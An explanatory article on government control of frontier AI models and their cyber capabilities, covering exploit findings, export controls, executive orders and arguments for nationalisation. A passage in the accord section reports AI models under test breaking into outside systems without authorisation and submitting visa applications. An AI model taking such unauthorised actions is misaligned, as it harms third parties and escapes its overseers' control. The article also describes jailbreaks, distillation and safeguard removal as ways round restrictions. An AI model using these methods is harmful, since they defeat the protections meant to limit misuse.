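# Government control of frontier AI and whether state access gives defenders an edge

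## Background: why powerful models matter to attackers, defenders and governments

Government control of frontier AI covers the ways states learn about, test, restrict or take over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train these models, and until recently they decided largely alone when to release a model and to whom. In 2026 governments began to share in that decision. Their main concern was cybersecurity, because the newest models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a release could shift the balance between attackers and defenders of computer systems.

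One argument for early government access is that defenders should have the strongest models first. A defender here is anyone authorised to protect a system, whether in a ministry, a bank or an open-source project (one whose code anybody may read and change). An attacker is anyone who uses a model to cause unauthorised harm, from a lone criminal to a hostile state. Both want much the same thing from a model, as the history of a single flaw shows.

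### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what its makers meant to prevent. An exploit is a program or sequence of inputs that uses the mistake, and a patch is a code change that fixes it. A vulnerability that the makers do not yet know about is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it.

FreeBSD, a free operating system that runs on many servers and storage devices, carried one such mistake for 17 years. Its network file-sharing code copied incoming data into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit. Any excess overwrote neighbouring memory, so a sender who chose the data carefully could take over the machine. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described how an unreleased Anthropic model found the flaw. They gave the model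 the source code on an isolated machine and asked it to look for vulnerabilities and to write exploits, which would help them decide which flaws to report first. The model went through several hundred files over several hours and, with no human help after the first request, produced a working exploit that gave complete control of the server.

An attacker would have made almost the same request. Attackers and defenders do the same work up to this point: they read the code, guess where it fails, run the program to test the guess, and build something that proves it. The exploit was useful for defence too. Anthropic's researchers might have judged the flaw harmless from the code alone, since FreeBSD has a protection against this kind of overflow. Only the working exploit showed that the protection did not apply. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for such work. Carlini and colleagues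 attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they wrote help with both patching and exploiting. A developer therefore cannot easily build a model that is good only at defence.

The two jobs separate once someone has proved the flaw. An attacker can use it at once, while a defender still has to get it repaired on every machine that has it. The repair itself was tiny. A FreeBSD developer with the user name markj (2026) wrote the change, *rpcsec_gss*, on 24 March, adding one check on the size of the incoming data, and a colleague committed it two days later. The FreeBSD Project, in *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026), announced the patch the same day and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude". It offered no workaround for machines running the affected component, so their owners had to install the update and restart. (Accounts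 differ on how exposed those machines were. The FreeBSD Project wrote that taking over the core of the system required an authenticated user; markj and Anthropic's researchers both wrote that it did not.)

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave their model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those 40 succeeded. The researchers acknowledged that the model may have remembered some published solutions, but they doubted that this explained the result. Exploiting a known flaw used to take a skilled person days or weeks. If it now takes hours, system owners have much less time to install a patch before someone exploits the flaw it fixes.

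Some owners cannot install a patch at all. In *Vuln in FreeBSD NFS*, a thread on the forum for TrueNAS storage products, one user pointed out that an older product ran mostly on FreeBSD 13.0, but the patch covered only 13.5 and later. The product was no longer supported, and the user doubted that anyone would adapt the fix. A forum post cannot establish how many such machines exist, but unsupported equipment is a common problem.

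The same model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security, that let a remote sender crash a machine. This repair went better. In *OpenBSD 7.9*, written for the German technology site heise, Plura reported that three lines of code fixed the flaw and that machines set to update themselves had the fix on 25 March, about two weeks before Anthropic told the public. Plura thought the flaw had probably never been used in practice. A powerful model's discoveries led to both repairs, but how many machines each repair reached depended on whether somebody still maintained them.

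### Claude Mythos Preview

The model in both cases was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that only the most skilled humans could still outdo AI at finding and exploiting such flaws.

Mythos Preview improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that a real attacker would also have to cross. In another case, Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model to work overnight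 on a way to take control of a remote machine, and it had produced a complete exploit by morning.

Anthropic made these measurements of its own model, and outsiders could check few of them. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so Anthropic withheld the details. Security contractors it hired reviewed a sample of 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, the model produced no successful remote attack, although it did find ways for a person with an ordinary account to gain full control.

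Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks as one of the primary reasons. The company also wanted better safeguards (the refusals, filters and account checks that limit what a model will do for a user) and planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous model. In the meantime, it gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and software maintainers under Project Glasswing to open a defender's window, a period in which defenders can use a capability before attackers have an equivalent.

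Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, but they allow that attackers could gain first if developers release models carelessly. They cite the fuzzer as a precedent, a tool that feeds a program random input until it crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now also a standard part of defence. The precedent is hopeful but incomplete, because a fuzzer only finds the crash and a person had to work out how to exploit it, whereas Mythos Preview can often work out the exploit as well.

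Outside evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023 that has studied more than 30 frontier systems. AISI had built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take human experts 20 hours. In April, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also solved a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

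Those networks were small and weakly protected, nobody was defending them, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that it could attack poorly secured organisations once it had a foothold inside, but not how it would fare against a good security team.

Some observers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, set out their case that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch had led to no catastrophe. AISI's figures support the comparison, since GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because intrusions can take months to come to light and a model can have a capability before many criminals have learned to use it.

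Models have since become more capable. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into its hardest and much better secured test network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) noted that the network still had no security staff responding to the attack, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

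### How a restricted capability spreads

A developer can sell the same model with stricter safeguards for some customers than for others. Since October 2026, Anthropic has offered qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, with filters that block less of their work than those applied to ordinary customers.

Attackers have several ways around this arrangement. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. It lets the attacker use the developer's own model, at least until the developer notices and fixes the flaw. Distillation is slower. Someone collects a large number of a strong model's answers and trains a second model on them. The second model gains some of the first one's ability and need not have any of its safeguards.

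An attacker can also wait for an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. People who run such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. In one comparison, AISI put an open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. A government that restricts a frontier model is therefore delaying attackers, and the value of the restriction depends on what defenders do during the delay.

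### Three comparisons

Debate about state access often merges three separate comparisons, and evidence about one of them can mislead about the others.

Policy can most directly change how government access to models compares with that of private users. Officials may have a stronger model than the public can buy, an earlier one, or one with fewer safeguards. The United States has made such access a policy aim. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". But some private users may have the same model as an intelligence agency, such as a bank or cloud company among a developer's trusted partners, the organisations that receive a restricted model before the public.

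Governments find it harder to get ahead of the developers' own staff, because the developer trains the model and so has it first. Outside testers see only the version they receive. The success rate AISI measured for Mythos Preview doubled when it obtained a newer checkpoint. Even with access before launch, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest network, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts.

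The comparison that matters for security is between defenders and attackers, and it depends on more than which models each side has. Defenders have to find the flaws that attackers would find, write patches and get them installed in time. A state can have better models than private users and still fail at this work. The UK government tests frontier models before launch, yet The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) listed a UK government department, the Canadian government and the European Commission among the recent targets of AI-assisted attacks. Evaluating models is a separate job from maintaining a ministry's servers, and the institute that does the first does not do the second. The attacks show that early access is not protection in itself, but they do not show that it is useless, because there is no count of the attacks it may have prevented.

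Defenders can also gain without any government lead. In the FreeBSD case, a company employee reported the flaw, an open-source project fixed it, and the advisory credited no government body.

### Degrees of government involvement

Governments can involve themselves in frontier AI to very different degrees:

- Disclosure: developers tell the government which models they have and what those models can do.
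- Voluntary testing: developers let officials examine a model by agreement, as Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites them to do in the United States.
- Mandatory testing: the law requires an evaluation before release, as some bills in Congress propose.
- Control of who gets access: officials decide, or strongly influence, which organisations may use a model and in what order.
- Power to block: the government can stop a release or have a model withdrawn.
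- Ownership: the state owns frontier development or commands it directly, which is nationalisation.

The list runs roughly from least to most control, but a government can skip steps. Gold reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (CNN, July 2026) that the White House had already used an export control against Anthropic and later lifted it, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. The Congressional Research Service said the export control required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model. The administration had blocked one model and influenced access to another while its own testing scheme was still voluntary and not yet public.

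## How governments regulate and restrict frontier models

President Trump signed the order behind the voluntary testing scheme on 2 June 2026. Ten days later, his Commerce Department issued an export control that led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide. Unlike the testing scheme, the export control was binding. Much of what the US government did in the following months fell between voluntary and mandatory. Its requests and agreements carried no stated penalty, but the companies it approached had just seen a competitor lose its newest product.

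### Executive Order 14409

The order built on smaller arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. In early May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to government testing. Company sources told Axios that the companies cooperated because they wanted defensive tools to reach defenders sooner and hoped to avoid harsher measures (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

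A draft order followed within two weeks. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on 19 May, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Trump could have signed the order that week, but the signing slipped to June. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a new model, which industry representatives argued would slow their releases. The final version cut the limit to 30 days, which EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* calls the most significant change.

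The signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can attack computer systems, and to choose a threshold. A model that crosses the threshold is a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A developer can ask for this decision while still developing the model.

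If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date the partners get access, though news reports often describe them as the last month before public release. If the partners then have the model to themselves for a while, officials could get the model well over a month before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials the model for two days would still be within the terms. The order requires rules on confidentiality, security and use, but it doesn't limit the government to testing the model during that time.

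The final clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises the government to require a permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to Section 3. Elsewhere, the order preserves all the powers that agencies have under existing law, including export control.

Other parts of the order deal with defence directly. CISA had 30 days to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. None of these measures came with new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury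 had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

The same researchers thought the scheme could fall short if a major developer stayed out, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or 30 days was too little time to find the risks. Developers that take part may also face probing questions from officials about their models' design and training data. If a government collects these details in its own systems, foreign spies have a reason to attack those systems.

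Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). On 4 August the White House presented it to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details, and her sources described the document as a draft still under review.

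Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the procedure would probably mirror the evaluations already under way, and noted that companies outside the briefing would have to decide whether to accept terms they had not seen. In a letter before the meeting, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked for "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates from the White House" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

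### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June with safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity, and offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a limited group.

Anthropic's relations with the White House had soured before the launch. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story based largely on anonymous officials, traces the quarrel to the list of organisations given access to Mythos. Officials had approved the 111 recipients Anthropic showed them, but the company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. According to the officials, Anthropic took days to name the additional organisations, and one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of ties to China.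 Anthropic cut that company off. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted export controls at that point, but others in the administration thought that too drastic. A person close to Anthropic disputed part of this account, saying that the company had not withheld the partner's name and that the administration first threatened export controls on 12 June.

The immediate cause was Amazon's warning to the administration that it had found a security weakness in the new model. Officials then asked Trump to authorise the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. It required the company to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban covered allied governments, including Britain's, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. By midnight Anthropic had disabled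 both models for everyone instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality, as R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts.

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed someone had shown the government a jailbreak that consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

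Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities. Its own staff, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would, and had planned for that by making jailbreaks narrow or expensive, watching for them, and keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate them. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

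Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial, and the government has not published its evidence. But the technique does resemble ordinary defensive work, which is hard for any safeguard to distinguish from an attacker's preparations. The dispute over the partner list is at least as good an explanation for the government's severity as the jailbreak. One official also complained that Anthropic had ignored the voluntary testing regime under the new order, but officials were still designing that regime in June.

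Officials said they would lift the controls once Anthropic had made Fable harder to jailbreak and accounted for everyone who had received Mythos. The company's technical staff met them online that weekend and arrived in Washington on Sunday night, later than the officials had wanted.

On 26 June Commerce partly eased its controls. In a second letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter removed the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Forlini reported that, before the models returned to the market, the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security, in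 line with officials' demands in mid-June.

The controls lasted 18 days. For the first 14, Mythos 5's trusted partners lost access along with everyone else, although many were supposed to be using the model to protect critical systems. A start-up founder who had been writing software with Fable told the Post that losing it slowed him down but would not stop his business. The interruption could have mattered more to a team halfway through a search for vulnerabilities. No public account shows how much the shutdown set back such teams or whether it prevented any attacks.

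### Whether export law reaches a model's users

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known US export control on a particular frontier model. The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main authority over dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The act lets Commerce privately tell a company that a particular activity needs a licence because it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has fairly regularly sent these notices, which lawyers call "is-informed" letters, to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China.

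It is unclear whether anything is exported when a customer abroad uses Fable 5. A chip crosses a border when a company ships it, but the model stays where it is while the customer sends questions to a server and gets answers back. Lawfare noted that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives, evidently doubting that existing law was enough, passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to this kind of use.

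Law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised the possibility that the government could argue that the answers themselves are the export. The regulations control "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as software for conducting cyberattacks. According to an essay on the blog of the Harvard Law Review, this theory is a poor fit for what Commerce had done. Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models, without mentioning individual answers or the controlled items they might help to build. Commerce's export bureau has also taken the position that the mere possibility of access to information does not count as releasing it. In addition, a ban on all foreign use makes sense under Rozenshtein's theory only if Anthropic's filters fail to stop the dangerous answers.

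Some export lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless set out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. This argument is convincing when a company sends the model's parameters abroad, since that is plainly exporting software, but less convincing when a customer abroad types a question into the model.

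Export law also treats the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A software company in Texas with one Canadian engineer might therefore need a licence if its tools called Fable 5 in the background. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check for such hidden uses. Few companies could have found them all in one evening, which helps explain why Anthropic switched the models off altogether.

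Commerce lifted the controls before these questions were resolved, so a developer that received a similar letter tomorrow would face the same uncertainty. Wilful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, so most companies would obey the letter before challenging it in court.

### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

The White House sent OpenAI no such letter but asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the two worked closely together before the model's debut on 9 July. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Both cases came before the framework for voluntary reviews was ready.

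By 18 July, CNBC had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of organisations that would get their new models first. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use the models. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to "collaborate" with the government in choosing trusted partners, and no public rule requires them to. But the administration had already reviewed and approved Anthropic's list of 111 names, and it had considered export controls when the company went beyond the list. The letter of 26 June then made access to Mythos 5 depend on a list of entities that Commerce had accepted. OpenAI could see all this when it prepared GPT-5.6. A developer that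 has seen this has good reason to ask for approval even though the order only invites collaboration, and critics of such discretionary power object to this kind of pressure.

The practice also determines which defenders get access first. If officials can remove names from the list, they can keep a powerful model from a company with suspect owners, but they can also delay access for a foreign bank or a small software project that has flaws to fix.

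### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, the models' own behaviour became a concern alongside criminals and hostile states. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during testing in July. Anthropic eventually reported four cases in which its models entered outside systems without authorisation, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) described such incidents as the background to the August talks.

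Early government access does little about this problem. The agents caused harm while the developers were still testing them, and no outside attacker had to obtain the model, so a rule on who receives a model after testing would have come too late to prevent the harm.

The administration turned to the developers' own procedures on 29 September, when Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems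 are fixed.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The four commitments and the signatories are the same, so the two names appear to refer to one text. It has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, though the text allows that lawmakers might one day turn the measures into law. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, and Amazon, whose warning led to the Fable controls, did not sign.

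On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents that are not statutes. STL.News reported in *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) that on 4 October Trump then created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

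The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report. Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and its members include Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will examine standards for advanced models, civil liberties, the possible harm from too much regulation, and threats to finance, energy, transport, water and other services. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has cited that agency and the Federal Reserve as examples to follow in managing risk. House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer doubted that a task force without authority from Congress would produce lasting protection.

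The group's first task arose from another incident. A State Department spokesman told Semafor that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, the vice chair from the Pentagon, would build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first official meeting did not cover new laws or rules, but the charter calls for a study of whether reporting should become a legal duty.

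On 3 December members of the task force met the accord's six signatory companies and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives them as follows:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce how they will put their internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They also "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance.

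The auditors are thus due a month before the standards they would use to judge the companies. The White House also announced no penalty for missing a deadline. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about its practices, and its chairman helps lead the task force, but it is uncertain whether breaking a promise to the White House would count as deceiving consumers.

### Compulsory powers in the United States

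Apart from export law, the broadest existing power over developers comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically. It has let presidents demand information from companies and require them to fill government orders ahead of other customers' orders. President Biden used the power to demand information in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The order required companies training the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected the models' parameters and their safety test results. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

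A president could restore the reporting duty by a new order, provided the Act was in force. Priority contracts would go further, since they could require a developer to serve an agency before other customers. Neither power amounts to a licensing system, so even officials who used both would need another law to stop a model's release.

Congress could set rules by statute, and the Congressional Research Service mentioned two proposals in July. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation before deployment for certain models, but its main subject is discrimination. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is closer in subject to Executive Order 14409, with rules on transparency and on security testing for frontier models. Both proposals, like the Remote Access Security Act, have until 3 January 2027 to become law. Bills still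 pending when the Congress elected in the November midterms takes its seats that day will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

In its statement on the Fable controls, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

Some states have passed their own laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes comparable duties. California's legislature also passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly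 outside audits for the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The September accord calls for its signatories to arrange such audits voluntarily.

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel state laws by itself, so California's rules still apply to developers until a court or Congress decides otherwise.

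### The European Union and China

The EU has statutory power that Washington lacks. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models and adds duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

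Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents and examine a model itself or through experts it appoints. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can contest them before the EU's Court of Justice.

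The Commission, too, can take a model off the market, but the law sets out the grounds in advance and gives the company a way to appeal. Anthropic had asked for much the same in June. However, these powers work slowly, and they don't give officials a month of exclusive access to a model before its release or a say in which banks or hospitals receive it first. A developer may also choose not to offer its most capable model in Europe, which would leave the Commission with little to withdraw and European defenders without access to the model. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not determine what European intelligence services may do with a model.

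Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment before release and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses only internally. They mainly require developers to keep their services from producing prohibited content, such as material that threatens state power or national unity, so regulators learn little from them about whether a model can break into a server.

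China also controls exports through a published list of restricted technologies. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Its registration rules give it less control over open-weight models run abroad, because these don't depend on a service in China that the regulator could suspend.

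## The case for state leadership or ownership

Having a government own frontier models or lead their development would go further than the powers described so far. Some writers on national security want this because they doubt that a company can protect such a model from foreign spies. Others want it because they think a few rich owners should not control such a powerful technology.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

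Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the security case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), he meant the series to alert the American elite, as George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had done about the Soviet Union. He also runs an AI hedge fund, which Fortune put at $1.5 billion, so he has a financial interest in rapid progress.

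His chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, starts from the military importance of superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans rather than AI in the general sense the US government currently uses. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war and that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. An enemy with superintelligence could hack at a superhuman level, attack America's nuclear forces with stealthy drones or create new biological weapons. America would first use its own superintelligence to find countermeasures. Civilian uses would follow, as the Boeing 707 airliner followed the company's bombers.

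The rest of the argument depends on this premise. The 2026 cyber results make it more plausible, but a model that can break into test networks is still far from one that could make an arsenal obsolete.

Aschenbrenner next argues that private companies cannot resist state espionage. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he points out that a finished model is a file, so a thief who copies it gets the product of years of work and enormous spending. He worries as much about training methods, which a researcher can explain to a rival in a short conversation. Google DeepMind published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4. On Aschenbrenner's reading, a developer needs level 3 to stop a state like North Korea and level 4 to have any chance against the most capable states. DeepMind admitted in 2024 that it was at level 0.

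An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that even if the companies ran a crash security programme, China could probably steal a model if it made the theft its top priority. Only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. Such a project would keep its data centres off the internet and guard them like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances, work in secure rooms under constant monitoring and get a colleague's approval before running any code. The NSA would test the defences. A company can copy some of these measures, but it cannot vet employees as an intelligence agency does or imprison them for leaking.

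One anonymous estimate is weak support for such a large claim, but others share the worry. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up a national programme, states that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. In 2026, after the release of Mythos Preview, *Closing the AI Security Gap* still found the companies' security inadequate for the models they use internally. Weak security is easier to demonstrate than theft, and the public record does not show how much China has taken.

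Aschenbrenner would worry about who gives the orders even at a perfectly secure company. "You can't have random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button," he writes. The US armed forces could already overthrow the government, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained them. AI developers' own safeguards have a much shorter record. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days. Competition also makes it hard for any one company to pause when a model looks unsafe, and Aschenbrenner expects ordinary regulation to be too slow once AI systems start to improve themselves.

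He concludes that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and predicts a government project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He insists that this is mainly a forecast. He thinks Washington will step in whether or not it does the job well, so it should start early rather than in the middle of a crisis.

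### How the forecast has fared

Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration to change attitudes in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and one of his examples was a model that hacked critical systems by itself. Mythos Preview came close enough to that in April 2026, and within two months the government had a plan for early access and had forced a developer to withdraw two models. The idea of a government project also spread beyond his readers. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

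Even some executives took the prospect of government control seriously. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quoted Altman as saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. In June, Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, said he had been warning fellow executives for six months that their companies would be nationalised (Fortune, 2026).

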